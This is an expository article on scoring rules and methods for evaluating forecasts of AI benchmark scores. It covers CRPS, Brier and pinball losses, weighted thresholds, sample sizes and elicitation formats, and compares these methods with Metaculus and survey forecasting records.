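CRPS has the same unit as the benchmark score. If a forecaster is certain of a single value, CRPS equals the distance between that value and the result. A forecaster certain of 66 would therefore get 3 points for a result of 69 and 5 for 71. The forecaster with the wider distribution does better in both cases but would do worse if the result were exactly 66, scoring 1.9 instead of 0.

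Dividing CRPS by the range of possible scores gives the average Brier score across all thresholds. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, a CRPS of 2.3 points becomes 0.023. This is far lower than the Brier score of 0.10 for the threshold of 70 because the average includes many thresholds that were never in doubt.

The logarithmic score also works for distributions, using the height of the forecast curve at the actual result. It penalises overconfidence much more heavily than CRPS does. Suppose the result is 85, and two forecasters predicted a mean of 66, one with a standard deviation of 8 and the other with 4. Their CRPS values are 14.5 and 16.7, but their logarithmic scores are 5.8 and 13.6. Metaculus found a similar difference when comparing two ways of combining its users' forecasts on AI questions. A method that made the combined forecast more extreme did about as well as the simple median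 by CRPS but worse by the logarithmic score, because the crowd was already overconfident on some questions.

Some forecasters give only a few quantiles, such as the value they think the score has a 90% chance of staying below. The pinball loss scores each quantile separately. If a forecaster states q as the 90th percentile and the result is y, the loss is

- 0.9 × (y − q) if the result is above q
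- 0.1 × (q − y) if the result is below q

In the example, the 90th percentile is 76.25, so a result of 71 gives a loss of about 0.5 and a result of 85 gives a loss of about 7.9. With these weights, forecasters also minimize their expected loss by reporting the 90th percentile they actually believe. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 0.1 per point if the result is lower and reduces it by 0.9 per point if the result is higher. These effects balance when the chance of a lower result is 90%, which is true at the 90th percentile. For other quantiles, the weights change to match the percentage. Averaging the pinball loss over all quantiles and doubling it gives CRPS.

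### Giving some thresholds more weight

CRPS counts an error at a threshold of 30 as much as one at 90, even if nobody has any use for a forecast about 30. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, solve this by multiplying the Brier score at each threshold by a chosen weight before adding them up:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

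Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary CRPS, and putting all the weight on a single threshold gives the Brier score for that threshold. The rule stays proper as long as the reviewer chooses the weights without looking at the result.

Suppose a reviewer cares only about thresholds of 70 and above, and gives them a weight of 1 and all others 0. *Weighted scoring rules*, in the documentation of the statistics package scoringrules, mentions an equivalent method of transforming the forecast and the result and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. Here, the transformation replaces every score below 70 with 70. The table shows how the same forecast scores under the three rules.

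| Actual score | Brier score at 70 | CRPS | CRPS for thresholds of 70 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 11.6 | 0.3 |
| 66 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 69 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 71 | 0.48 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 85 | 0.48 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The Brier score depends only on how much probability a forecaster puts on each side of the threshold, not on how far from the threshold that probability lies. CRPS rewards probability close to the actual score, so a result of 50 counts as a large miss even though the forecaster correctly expected a fail. The weighted version ignores how far a system falls short of 70 but counts how far it exceeds 70, which would suit a developer who needs to know how much a system might exceed a safety threshold. Weighting thresholds is different from penalizing a missed pass more than a false alarm, and the difference matters for dangerous capabilities.

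Weighting a scoring rule also doesn't make it easier to identify the better forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated tests that compared a correct forecast with a slightly wrong one. Weighted rules generally detected the difference no more often than unweighted ones, and the ordinary logarithmic score came close to the theoretical best.

### When two proper rules disagree

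A forecaster who knows the true distribution gets the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. But two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in opposite orders. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found this with language models.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark built from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete for land, money and technology. Computer players played each game, and the researchers gave the language models a written report of the situation at turn 60. The models then predicted the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. There were 4,655 binary questions, such as whether a civilisation's treasury would exceed some amount, and 2,310 continuous questions, such as how large the treasury would be. The models answered each continuous question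 with five quantiles. The researchers generated the games themselves, so the models could not have seen the answers during training.

Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index and checked whether the more capable ones forecast better. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models forecast better.

| Questions | Scoring rule | Rank correlation with capability |
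|---|---|---|
| Binary | Brier score | +0.45 |
| Continuous, turn 90 | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Continuous, turn 270 | CRPS | −0.42 |

The question format does not explain the reversal. For the four quantities that often fell during a game, Merrill and colleagues also used the models' quantiles to calculate the probability of exceeding the median outcome. By Brier score, these derived forecasts had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, while the quantiles they came from had a correlation of −0.51 by CRPS. This doesn't show whether derived probabilities are more accurate than direct ones, because they report how the scores vary with capability, not each method's average score.

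Lee and colleagues also report an average Brier score of 0.264 at turn 270 for nine selected models, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A positive correlation with capability shows only that the more capable models tended to forecast better than the others.

The reversal comes from the top of the distributions. When a quantity was growing quickly, the more capable models raised their high estimates to match. This helped when growth continued, but when a war or a collapse ended it, their 90th percentiles were far too high. The correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation at the 10th percentile stayed flat.

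This can improve one score and make the other much worse. Suppose a treasury has a 40% chance of growing to 1,000 gold and a 60% chance of collapsing to 100, and the threshold is 500. A bold forecaster correctly gives growth a 40% chance but expects the treasury to reach 5,000 gold if it grows. A cautious forecaster gives growth only a 20% chance but correctly expects it to reach 1,000.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected CRPS |
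|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.24 | 856 |
| Cautious | 0.28 | 252 |

The bold forecaster does better at the threshold, where 1,000 and 5,000 are the same answer, but has more than three times the CRPS.

At turn 270, only 61% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, so most models' high estimates were too low too often. The more capable models came closer to the correct 90%, so they were better calibrated in this sense, but they still had a worse CRPS because calibration measures how often an estimate is too high, not by how much.

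To test the explanation, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention reduced them. More capable models tended to be less accurate on these by CRPS (a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy). When cases grew linearly before a similar drop, more capable models tended to be more accurate (+0.61). In the Llama 3.1 family, increasing a model's size and training it to be an assistant each made long-range forecasts of the epidemics worse.

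The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases (−0.54), US house prices (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59). The researchers chose these three data sets because growth had broken down in each, so aggressive forecasts had little chance of succeeding. Their measles data are stronger evidence because they include all 1,339 suitable records from 1928 to 1962, each covering one state in one season, whether the outbreak was severe or mild. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. With Brier scores, the correlation remained positive at all nine thresholds they tried. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

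The correlations are imprecise because each compares at most 30 models. The 95% interval for the result at turn 270 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Keeping only one model from each group of closely related ones strengthened the correlation to −0.68. However, the treasury questions contributed a lot, and without them the correlation for the other quantities that often fell was −0.26 at turn 270, which could be due to chance. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones.

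None of these series are AI benchmark scores. A percentage score can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a forecast can overshoot. METR's time horizons have no ceiling and have grown exponentially, so they look more like the series that caused trouble. Over two years, doubling every four months multiplies a time horizon by 64, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11. A forecaster who allowed for the faster pace could get a very poor CRPS, measured in hours, if growth turned out to be slow. Scoring the logarithm of the time horizon would reduce this problem by measuring errors in doublings instead of hours.

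The study also didn't test rapid growth that continues without a break. High estimates should help in such a series, and many of the AI forecasts described earlier turned out too low. So the findings support scoring the whole distribution, but they don't show that bold forecasts of AI progress do badly.

### Judging forecasts only by what happened

Asking who predicted a surprising AI result is a poor way to find good forecasters. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 10% chance of passing an evaluation, and ten pass. One forecaster gives every system a 10% chance, and another gives every system a 90% chance. The second would get credit for predicting all ten passes, even though the first gave the right probabilities.

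| Forecaster | Brier score on all 100 questions | Brier score on the ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Always says 90% | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Anyone who looked only at the ten passes would trust the wrong person. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They note that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, people attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it.

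Predictive distributions have the same problem. In a simulation whose results had a standard deviation of 1, Lerch and colleagues compared three forecasters by CRPS, first on all the results and then on only the highest 5%.

| Forecaster | All results | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best use of the available signal | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Ignores the signal and gives the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
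| Uses the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The forecaster with an absurd bias ranks last when scored on all the results but first when scored on only the extreme ones. This reversal disappears when the signal is strong enough to make results easy to predict, but forecasts of AI progress a year ahead are rarely that certain.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem because it emphasizes high thresholds but still counts every result. A forecaster who exaggerates gets a worse score whenever the high results don't occur. When Lerch and colleagues applied it to the same three forecasters, with weight only on the range of the highest 5%, the biased one came last again.

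Reporting passes and fails separately does not help either. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, even when every result is included. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8 for many benchmarks, all with a threshold of 70. The systems that pass will score 75.1 on average, so the forecasts for them will look nine points too low. The systems that fail will average 61.9, so the forecasts for them will look four points too high. Both gaps appear even though the forecaster is unbiased. Sorting by forecast avoids this problem, so a reviewer can take all the questions on which the forecast was 30% and check how many resolved Yes.

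Selection by outcome can also happen by accident. A question about whether a system will pass an evaluation by the end of 2030 can resolve Yes as soon as one passes, but usually can't resolve No until the deadline. A reviewer who collects all the resolved questions in 2026 will find only Yes answers among those with a 2030 deadline, which favours forecasters who expect fast progress. Including only questions whose original deadline has passed removes this bias.

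### How many questions are enough?

Two forecasters' scores on the same questions can differ by luck alone. The number of questions needed to tell them apart depends on the average difference between their scores, d, and the standard deviation of that difference from question to question, s. For a test with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

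If the average Brier scores differ by 0.02 and s is 0.2, this gives 28², or about 780 questions. With only 20 questions, the same test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.125 or more. That is half the gap between perfect foresight and answering 50% every time.

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports similar results from a simulation comparing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with others whose forecasts contain random errors. With 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with errors half as large did so about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in ability was statistically significant in fewer than half of the simulated tournaments.

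Brier scores can take hundreds of questions to reveal that a forecaster is consistently wrong by about ten percentage points. On questions with even odds, this error worsens the expected score by only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so detecting it takes about 780 questions. One reader objected that if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters, the difference between them may not matter, but the author replied that a consistent error of this size does matter.

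Luck affects a single forecaster's score too. In its analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, Metaculus calculated how its crowd would have scored if the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the time, the crowd would by chance have received a worse Brier score than its actual 0.207.

Scoring the whole distribution can reduce the number of benchmarks needed to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8. One forecaster predicts exactly this, and another predicts a mean of 61 with the same standard deviation. Telling them apart takes about 210 independent benchmarks using Brier scores at a threshold of 70, but about 82 using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

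All these numbers assume that the questions are independent. As the previous section explained, several thresholds on one benchmark share a single result. If m questions have a correlation of r between their score differences, they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, five thresholds on one benchmark are worth about 1.7 questions. A reviewer with 20 unrelated benchmarks and five thresholds on each therefore has the equivalent of 33 questions, not 100. Averaging the scores for each benchmark before comparing forecasters avoids overstating the evidence.

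Results on different benchmarks are also usually correlated, because one new training method can raise scores on many of them in the same year. If the correlation is 0.2, 20 benchmarks provide only about as much information as four independent ones, and adding more from the same year cannot raise that number above five. Reviewers therefore need forecasts from several years, including some when progress was slower than expected.

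## Does predicting the score first beat predicting pass or fail directly?

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares derived and direct forecasts on AI evaluations. The arguments for each come from statistical theory, experiments in which people forecast things like temperatures and football games, and forecasting records that Metaculus analysed for other purposes. In theory, derived forecasts should do better as long as the predicted distribution of scores has roughly the right shape. The experiments suggest that people often get the shape wrong when they have to supply the distribution themselves, although some ways of asking for it help.

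### What the scores add

Forecasting questions often ask about a threshold that no system has reached. Suppose the best reported score on a benchmark was 20%, 40% and 60% at the end of the last three years, and the threshold is 70%. The pass-or-fail record is three fails, so it doesn't show that scores are approaching the threshold. A straight line fitted to the three scores in log-odds predicts about 79% a year later. If that forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability of passing is about 82%.

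Scores are still more useful when the record includes both passes and fails. Suppose n independent results, such as the gaps between past forecasts and actual scores, come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. A forecaster wants the probability p that the next result will reach a threshold X. The simplest direct forecast is the share of past results that reached X, which has a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

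A derived forecast uses the sample mean m and the sample standard deviation s instead. Let z = (X − μ)/σ be the threshold's true distance above the mean, so that p = 1 − Φ(z). The forecaster estimates z as (X − m)/s. In large samples, m has a variance of σ²/n, s has a variance of about σ²/(2n), and their errors are independent. A small error in m changes the estimate of z by 1/σ times that error, and a small error in s changes it by z/σ times that error. The estimate of z therefore has a variance of

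(1 + z²/2) / n

The probability of passing changes by φ(z) for each unit of z, so the variance of the derived forecast is this figure multiplied by φ(z)². Dividing by the variance of the simple count gives

φ(z)²(1 + z²/2) / [p(1 − p)]

| Threshold's distance above the mean (z) | Chance of passing | Variance of derived forecast, relative to the count | Pass-or-fail results needed to match 100 scores |
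|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 16% | 66% | 152 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 39% | 254 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 8% | about 1,250 |

The advantage of predicting the score first hardly changes between the first two rows because an error in the estimated spread does no harm when the threshold is at the mean but matters more as the threshold moves away. If the forecaster already knows the spread, the term z²/2 disappears and the first three ratios become 64%, 44% and 13%, which equal the shares of information about the mean that pass-or-fail results keep.

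With 20 past results and a threshold two standard deviations above the mean, there is a 63% chance that none of the results passed. The count would then put the chance of passing at zero, which a fitted normal curve never does. The derived forecast is also imprecise, because the true probability is only 2.3% and the formula gives a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the count.

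A single distribution also gives consistent probabilities across thresholds. Someone who judges each threshold separately might give a 20% chance of reaching 75 and a 25% chance of reaching 80, which can't both be right because any score that reaches 80 also reaches 75. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. If the mean is five points too low, the probability of passing will be too low at every threshold.

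### When the curve has the wrong shape

All of these gains depend on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. The scores might instead follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve but produces extreme values more often. The table compares it with a normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Threshold's distance above the mean | Actual chance of passing | Chance according to the normal curve |
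|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.69% | 0.13% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.31% | 0.003% |

When the pass mark is three standard deviations from the mean, the normal curve underestimates the chance of a pass by a factor of about five, and at four standard deviations, by a factor of about a hundred. Closer to the mean, it overestimates that chance. Collecting more scores reduces the random error in the mean and standard deviation, but it does not correct the shape of the curve.

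A simple count has no such bias, so it eventually becomes more accurate. Its standard error falls below the normal curve's bias with more than about 18 results at one standard deviation, and with more than 220 at three. Forecasters seldom have that many comparable results, so counting passes does little to solve the problem of rare breakthroughs. They can use a distribution with fatter tails, but they can learn little from a short record about how fat to make them.

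The wrong shape can also cause large errors for events that are not rare. Suppose a new training method has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the best score will be around 85, and if not, it will be around 55, with a standard deviation of 4 either way. The true chance of reaching 80 is about 45%. A single normal curve with the same overall mean and spread gives only 26%, because it peaks at 70, where a score is very unlikely. A forecaster who knows about the new method can avoid this error by using one curve for each outcome.

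A worse distribution can still give a better probability at one threshold, as Merrill and colleagues found with forecasts of strategy games.

### What a score model can leave out

A direct forecast can account for anything that affects whether the question resolves Yes. Suppose a curve gives a system an 80% chance of being able to pass, but there is a 25% chance that nobody will publish a result before the deadline, regardless of the system's ability. The probability of a reported pass is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A forecaster who considers only the score the system could get would say 80%, which is 20 percentage points too high.

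Thresholds can also change how people behave. A company that wants to announce a score of 90% might keep improving its harness until it gets there. That would make 90% or 91% more likely than 88% or 89%, which a smooth curve would not capture.

Some events depend on more than one score. If a pass requires 70% on each of two benchmarks, and a system has a 31% chance of reaching that on each, its chance of passing is about 10% if the results are independent but 31% if it always reaches 70% on both or neither. The separate distributions of the two scores are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to calculate the chance of a pass. Economists have the same problem when they forecast a recession defined as two consecutive quarters of falling output, since the probability depends on how the two quarters are related.

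Derived forecasts can include all of this if the forecaster models the published score, allows for behaviour near the threshold and estimates how different scores are related. But each addition requires another assumption, and a direct forecaster may find it easier to judge the event as a whole.

Thinking about the most likely value can also distract people from the probability they need. In 2024, Metaculus asked professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs whether China's youth unemployment rate for August would be above 18.0%. The professionals gave a 6% chance and the programs 62%, and the answer was Yes. One professional agreed with others that the median outcome was a decrease. But a median below the threshold only means that the chance of exceeding it is below 50%. To get from there to 6%, forecasters also have to judge how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Metaculus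 lists this question among the programs' biggest wins, so it illustrates a possible mistake but doesn't show how often professionals make it.

### Asking people for a distribution

Two common ways to get a distribution of scores from a person are to ask for quantiles or to ask for the probability of reaching each of several scores. The second method builds the distribution from direct pass-or-fail forecasts, so predicting a score and predicting a pass partly overlap.

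*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) tested both methods. Asking about fixed values was slightly but consistently better, with more accurate and precise estimates and answers more often in the right order. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

Other experiments found a larger difference when they compared giving a range with judging one. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, the range is usually too narrow. In *Subjective probability intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that this overconfidence almost disappeared when people instead judged the probability that the same ranges contained the answer. They also tested a procedure that asks people how likely a range is to contain the answer, then widens or narrows it until the stated probability reaches the target. This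 reduced overconfidence too, but people went back to giving narrow ranges when the format changed.

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) proposed a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). The full range of possible values is divided into smaller ranges, and the forecaster gives a probability for each, with the total fixed at 100%. A program then calculates a 90% interval from these probabilities. In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents predicted the city's high temperature one month ahead in three formats.

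| Format | Average width of the 90% interval | Share of intervals containing the actual temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A range that is 90% likely to contain the answer | 23.6°F | 74% |
| Separate 5th and 95th percentiles | 33.2°F | 74% |
| SPIES | 31.8°F | 88% |

In a second experiment, on temperatures in Washington, DC, SPIES again did better, with a hit rate of 74% compared with 29% for people who gave a 90% range directly. But its intervals were still too narrow.

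Score intervals that are too narrow push the pass-or-fail forecasts derived from them towards 0% or 100%. If a forecaster's distribution is normal and has the right mean, but their 90% intervals contain the actual score only 74% of the time, their standard deviation is about two thirds of what it should be. They would then give about a 7% chance of passing when the true chance is 16%. If their intervals contained the score 88% of the time, they would give about 15%.

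These experiments depend on very few outcomes. The actual temperatures ranged from 67°F to 73°F in the first experiment and from 31°F to 40°F in the second, so every participant in an experiment was predicting nearly the same value. The hit rates could have been quite different if those days had been warmer or colder. The midpoints of SPIES intervals were not significantly closer to the actual temperature than the midpoints of ordinary 90% ranges, so the benefit of SPIES seems to come from allowing for more uncertainty.

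### Does building a distribution make people less confident?

In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) offer another explanation for the success of SPIES. People who see a list of ranges may feel they should give each one some probability, even ones they consider impossible. This would widen their intervals without changing what they believe.

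Hu and Simmons did not test this explanation directly. To avoid the problem, they ran ten studies in which everyone reported their confidence in the same way, whether or not they had built a distribution. In the first study, which is the closest to a pass-or-fail forecast, 511 participants each predicted the winners of four American football games. Some gave probabilities for eight ranges of the points margin, while the others gave a 90% range for it. Everyone then stated the probability that their chosen team would win.

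Participants gave the chosen teams an average 68.9% chance of winning, but those teams won only 59.5% of the time. Building a distribution of possible margins first did little to correct this overconfidence. People who did so gave probabilities only 0.9 points lower than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the next study, building a distribution made people more confident. Fans predicted how many points a team would score, then stated the chance that their prediction was within five points. Those who had built a distribution put that chance about four percentage points higher than those who had not. Both groups were far too confident. On average, people thought they had a 60.5% chance of being that close, but only 37.7% of predictions were. A third study, about other people's preferences, found a similar rise in confidence whether people built the distribution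 before or after making their prediction. Building one did not make their predictions more accurate. Hu and Simmons think that building a distribution reinforces what people already believe.

These results are a reason not to ask someone to think about the whole distribution and then state a probability of passing. They provide less evidence about derived forecasts, which use the distribution itself. In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could compare intervals, those calculated from the distributions were wider than those people gave directly, as in the earlier research. Even if people put probability on extreme scores only because the form listed them, the resulting forecasts could still be better calibrated than their stated confidence. Hu and Simmons published their data, so anyone could add up each participant's probabilities for the winning margins and compare the total with that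 person's stated chance of a win.

Asking for a range also doesn't seem to help people make a better central estimate. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, some participants gave their best estimate before giving a range and others gave it afterwards. The order had no significant effect in eight of nine tests.

### How the form can change the forecast

The ranges listed on a forecasting form can affect the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found in five studies that people lean towards giving each range the same probability. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mix of a person's real support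 for an outcome and a starting belief that all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose someone believes a system has a 30% chance of scoring at least 70%, and their answer gives that belief three quarters of the weight. The other quarter goes to a forecast that gives every option the same probability.

| Ranges on the form | Equal share for scores of at least 70% | Stated chance of scoring at least 70% |
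|---|---|---|
| Below 70, 70 and above | 50% | 35% |
| Below 50, 50 to 60, 60 to 70, 70 and above | 25% | 29% |
| Below 70, 70 to 80, 80 to 90, 90 and above | 75% | 41% |

A binary question has the same problem because it divides outcomes into two. In this example, someone who believed the chance of passing was 5% would say 16%. Asking directly can therefore lead people to overestimate the chance of an unlikely pass, while a form with many ranges below the threshold can lead them to give a lower estimate.

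The SPIES experiments provide some evidence that the set of ranges people are shown has little effect on their forecasts. Two groups in the Washington study saw 10-degree ranges, but one group's ranges covered 100 degrees in total and the other's covered 200. The two groups' intervals had almost the same average width, at 33.4 and 33.5 degrees. The second group's would have been much wider if people had given a substantial equal share of probability to every range. However, people know roughly how cold or hot a city gets, and the ranges may influence them more on an unfamiliar benchmark.

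A contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, argues that no mathematical correction for narrow intervals will work consistently, though some psychological techniques might help a lot. Corrections can work for forecasting programs with a track record. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that adjusting programs' stated probabilities to match how often past events happened improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. A forecaster could similarly widen derived distributions if past results fell outside them too often, but AI is changing fast, so old errors may be a poor guide.

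### Why Metaculus' comparison doesn't settle it

In 2023, Metaculus compared its record on 64 binary and 88 continuous questions about AI. It concluded that its forecasters did better on the continuous ones.

| Forecast | Brier score, binary questions | CRPS, continuous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

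The baseline gives every binary question a 50% chance and spreads probability evenly over the range each continuous question allows. The crowd's score was 17% better than the baseline on binary questions and 44% better on continuous ones. Metaculus rescaled the outcomes to run from 0 to 1, which puts the two columns on a similar scale.

But the columns cover different questions, and the continuous ones may have been easier. The questions also go beyond AI capabilities to subjects such as investment, laws and hardware.

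Because CRPS covers every threshold, it also gives credit for easy ones. Suppose a benchmark's current record is 60%, and the final result is 70%. Someone who knows only that the record can't fall might spread the probability evenly from 60% to 100%. This forecast has a CRPS of 0.058, which is 53% better than the 0.123 for a baseline that spreads the probability evenly from 0% to 100%. On a binary question about whether the score will reach 80%, the same forecast gives a 50% chance, which is no better than a binary baseline of 50%. A forecaster can therefore show a larger improvement on continuous questions without any ability to predict whether a system will reach 80%.

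The Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme, did better than the crowd median on binary questions but slightly worse on continuous ones. This may be because the crowd was too cautious on binary questions but already too confident on some continuous ones, which would fit the research on narrow intervals. Other explanations are possible because the questions differed.

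### Later results by question type

Metaculus has since run tournaments that compare AI forecasting programs with professional forecasters on the same questions. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* gives examples of three question types from 2026: whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May (binary), the average US petrol price in April (numeric), and how March would rank among the warmest on record (multiple-choice).

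The table shows how a team of ten leading programs did against a team of ten professionals. A positive score means the programs did better. The figures come from Metaculus' analysis of the second quarter of 2025 and from its spring 2026 report.

| Question type | Programs' score, second quarter of 2025 | Programs' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.5 (63 questions) |
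| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.0 (9 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.5 (21 questions) |

In 2025, the programs were further behind the professionals on numeric questions than on binary ones. In 2026, they were ahead on numeric questions and still slightly behind on binary ones. Metaculus warns that there are too few questions of each type to draw firm conclusions. The scores also only compare the programs with the professionals on each type of question, so the programs could have come out ahead on numeric questions in 2026 even if both groups forecast them badly.

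Some of the difference in 2025 came from technical mistakes. One developer's biggest loss came on a numeric question where the program got the units wrong by a factor of about a million. Another developer reported that about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, often because the model gave percentiles in the wrong order, while 97% of runs on binary questions produced a valid forecast. A binary question needs only one number, which leaves less room for such errors. Metaculus rejected numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so the programs did not lose points for their worst numeric forecasts.

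The format a program uses to express its distribution may also matter. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one successful developer got better results by asking the model for a mean and standard deviation instead of percentiles. This is a single report, and the change also imposes a shape on the distribution, but it suggests that some numeric forecasts are poor because of the format rather than because the model lacks knowledge.

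### A test that would decide

A fair test would use the same events for both kinds of forecast. Researchers could choose a set of benchmarks and fix three thresholds on each, for example at the scores that AI systems would have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of reaching according to a simple trend. They would randomly divide forecasters into three groups. One would give a probability for each threshold, another would give quantiles for the score, and the third would assign probabilities to ranges covering all possible scores. The researchers would calculate the chance of reaching each threshold from the second and third groups' distributions.

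Everyone would need the same background information, resolution criteria and deadline. The groups should be separate because building a distribution can change the probability a person states afterwards. The questions should be about the best reported score, not the score a system could achieve, so that all three groups have to consider whether anyone will publish a result.

The researchers should use the Brier score for all three groups. Using CRPS for the distributions and the Brier score for the direct forecasts would repeat the problem with the 2023 comparison. Metaculus recommends choosing the scoring rule and the statistical analysis before collecting any data, because researchers can usually find a method afterwards that supports the answer they prefer.

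The analysis also has to allow for thresholds that share a result. Metaculus gives each question in a group of N related thresholds a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

With three thresholds, each question has a weight of 0.5, so a benchmark counts as 1.5 questions. The earlier formula for correlated questions gives the same number when the correlation is 0.5.

A test with people would need about 520 benchmarks, with three thresholds each, to detect a consistent error of ten percentage points. As the previous section showed, detecting an error of that size takes about 780 independent questions. With 40 benchmarks, researchers could reliably detect a consistent error only if it was about 36 points or more. They would need even more benchmarks if a single advance in AI raised many scores at once.

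Statistical models are easier to test because researchers can use past results. For example, researchers could take the scores that Ho and colleagues used to put benchmarks on a common scale, fit each method to the results of earlier AI models, and predict the results of later ones. The derived method would predict a score and its uncertainty, using both a normal curve and one with fatter tails. The direct method could be a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of passing without predicting the score. Both methods should use the same information, including past scores. Otherwise, one might do better only because it was fitted to scores while the other was fitted to passes and fails.

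Such a backtest would still contain fewer independent results than its size suggests, because many of the models share training methods. It would also test forecasts for individual models, while most forecasting questions are about the best reported score. To test forecasts of the best score, researchers would have to combine the models' results, which would again leave only a few records on each benchmark.

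Forecasters should also test an average of the direct pass/fail forecast and the one derived from the predicted score. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the average has 75% of the error variance of either one. Using both methods might then work better than choosing the more accurate one.

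## How accurate have forecasts of benchmark results been?

The 2025 survey used in several earlier examples also shows how well a large group can predict scores a year ahead. Binksmith and colleagues ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked for the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Between 345 and 380 of the 421 respondents answered each question, and just over a third of those also gave a valid 80% interval. Epoch AI compared the answers with the final scores.

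| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 | 80% intervals containing that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. Predicting no progress from the lower starting scores would have missed by 40. The advantage was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast missed by 7 points and repeating o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9.

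The forecast for OSWorld was 13 points too low and the one for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, but the two errors are almost equal in log-odds, at 0.57 and 0.55. The error for Cybench is still the largest, at 1.03.

The intervals also did well, with hit rates averaging 81%, whereas people in the temperature experiments gave ranges that were too narrow. But this average depends on only five outcomes, and the respondents who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld hit rate may also have been calculated before Epoch AI corrected the result upwards, in which case the true rate is probably lower. The same respondents were overconfident about the combined revenue of three AI companies, where only 58% of their intervals contained the result.

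### How o3 changed the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, which implies medians of around 11% and 51%. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right only because these errors offset each other.

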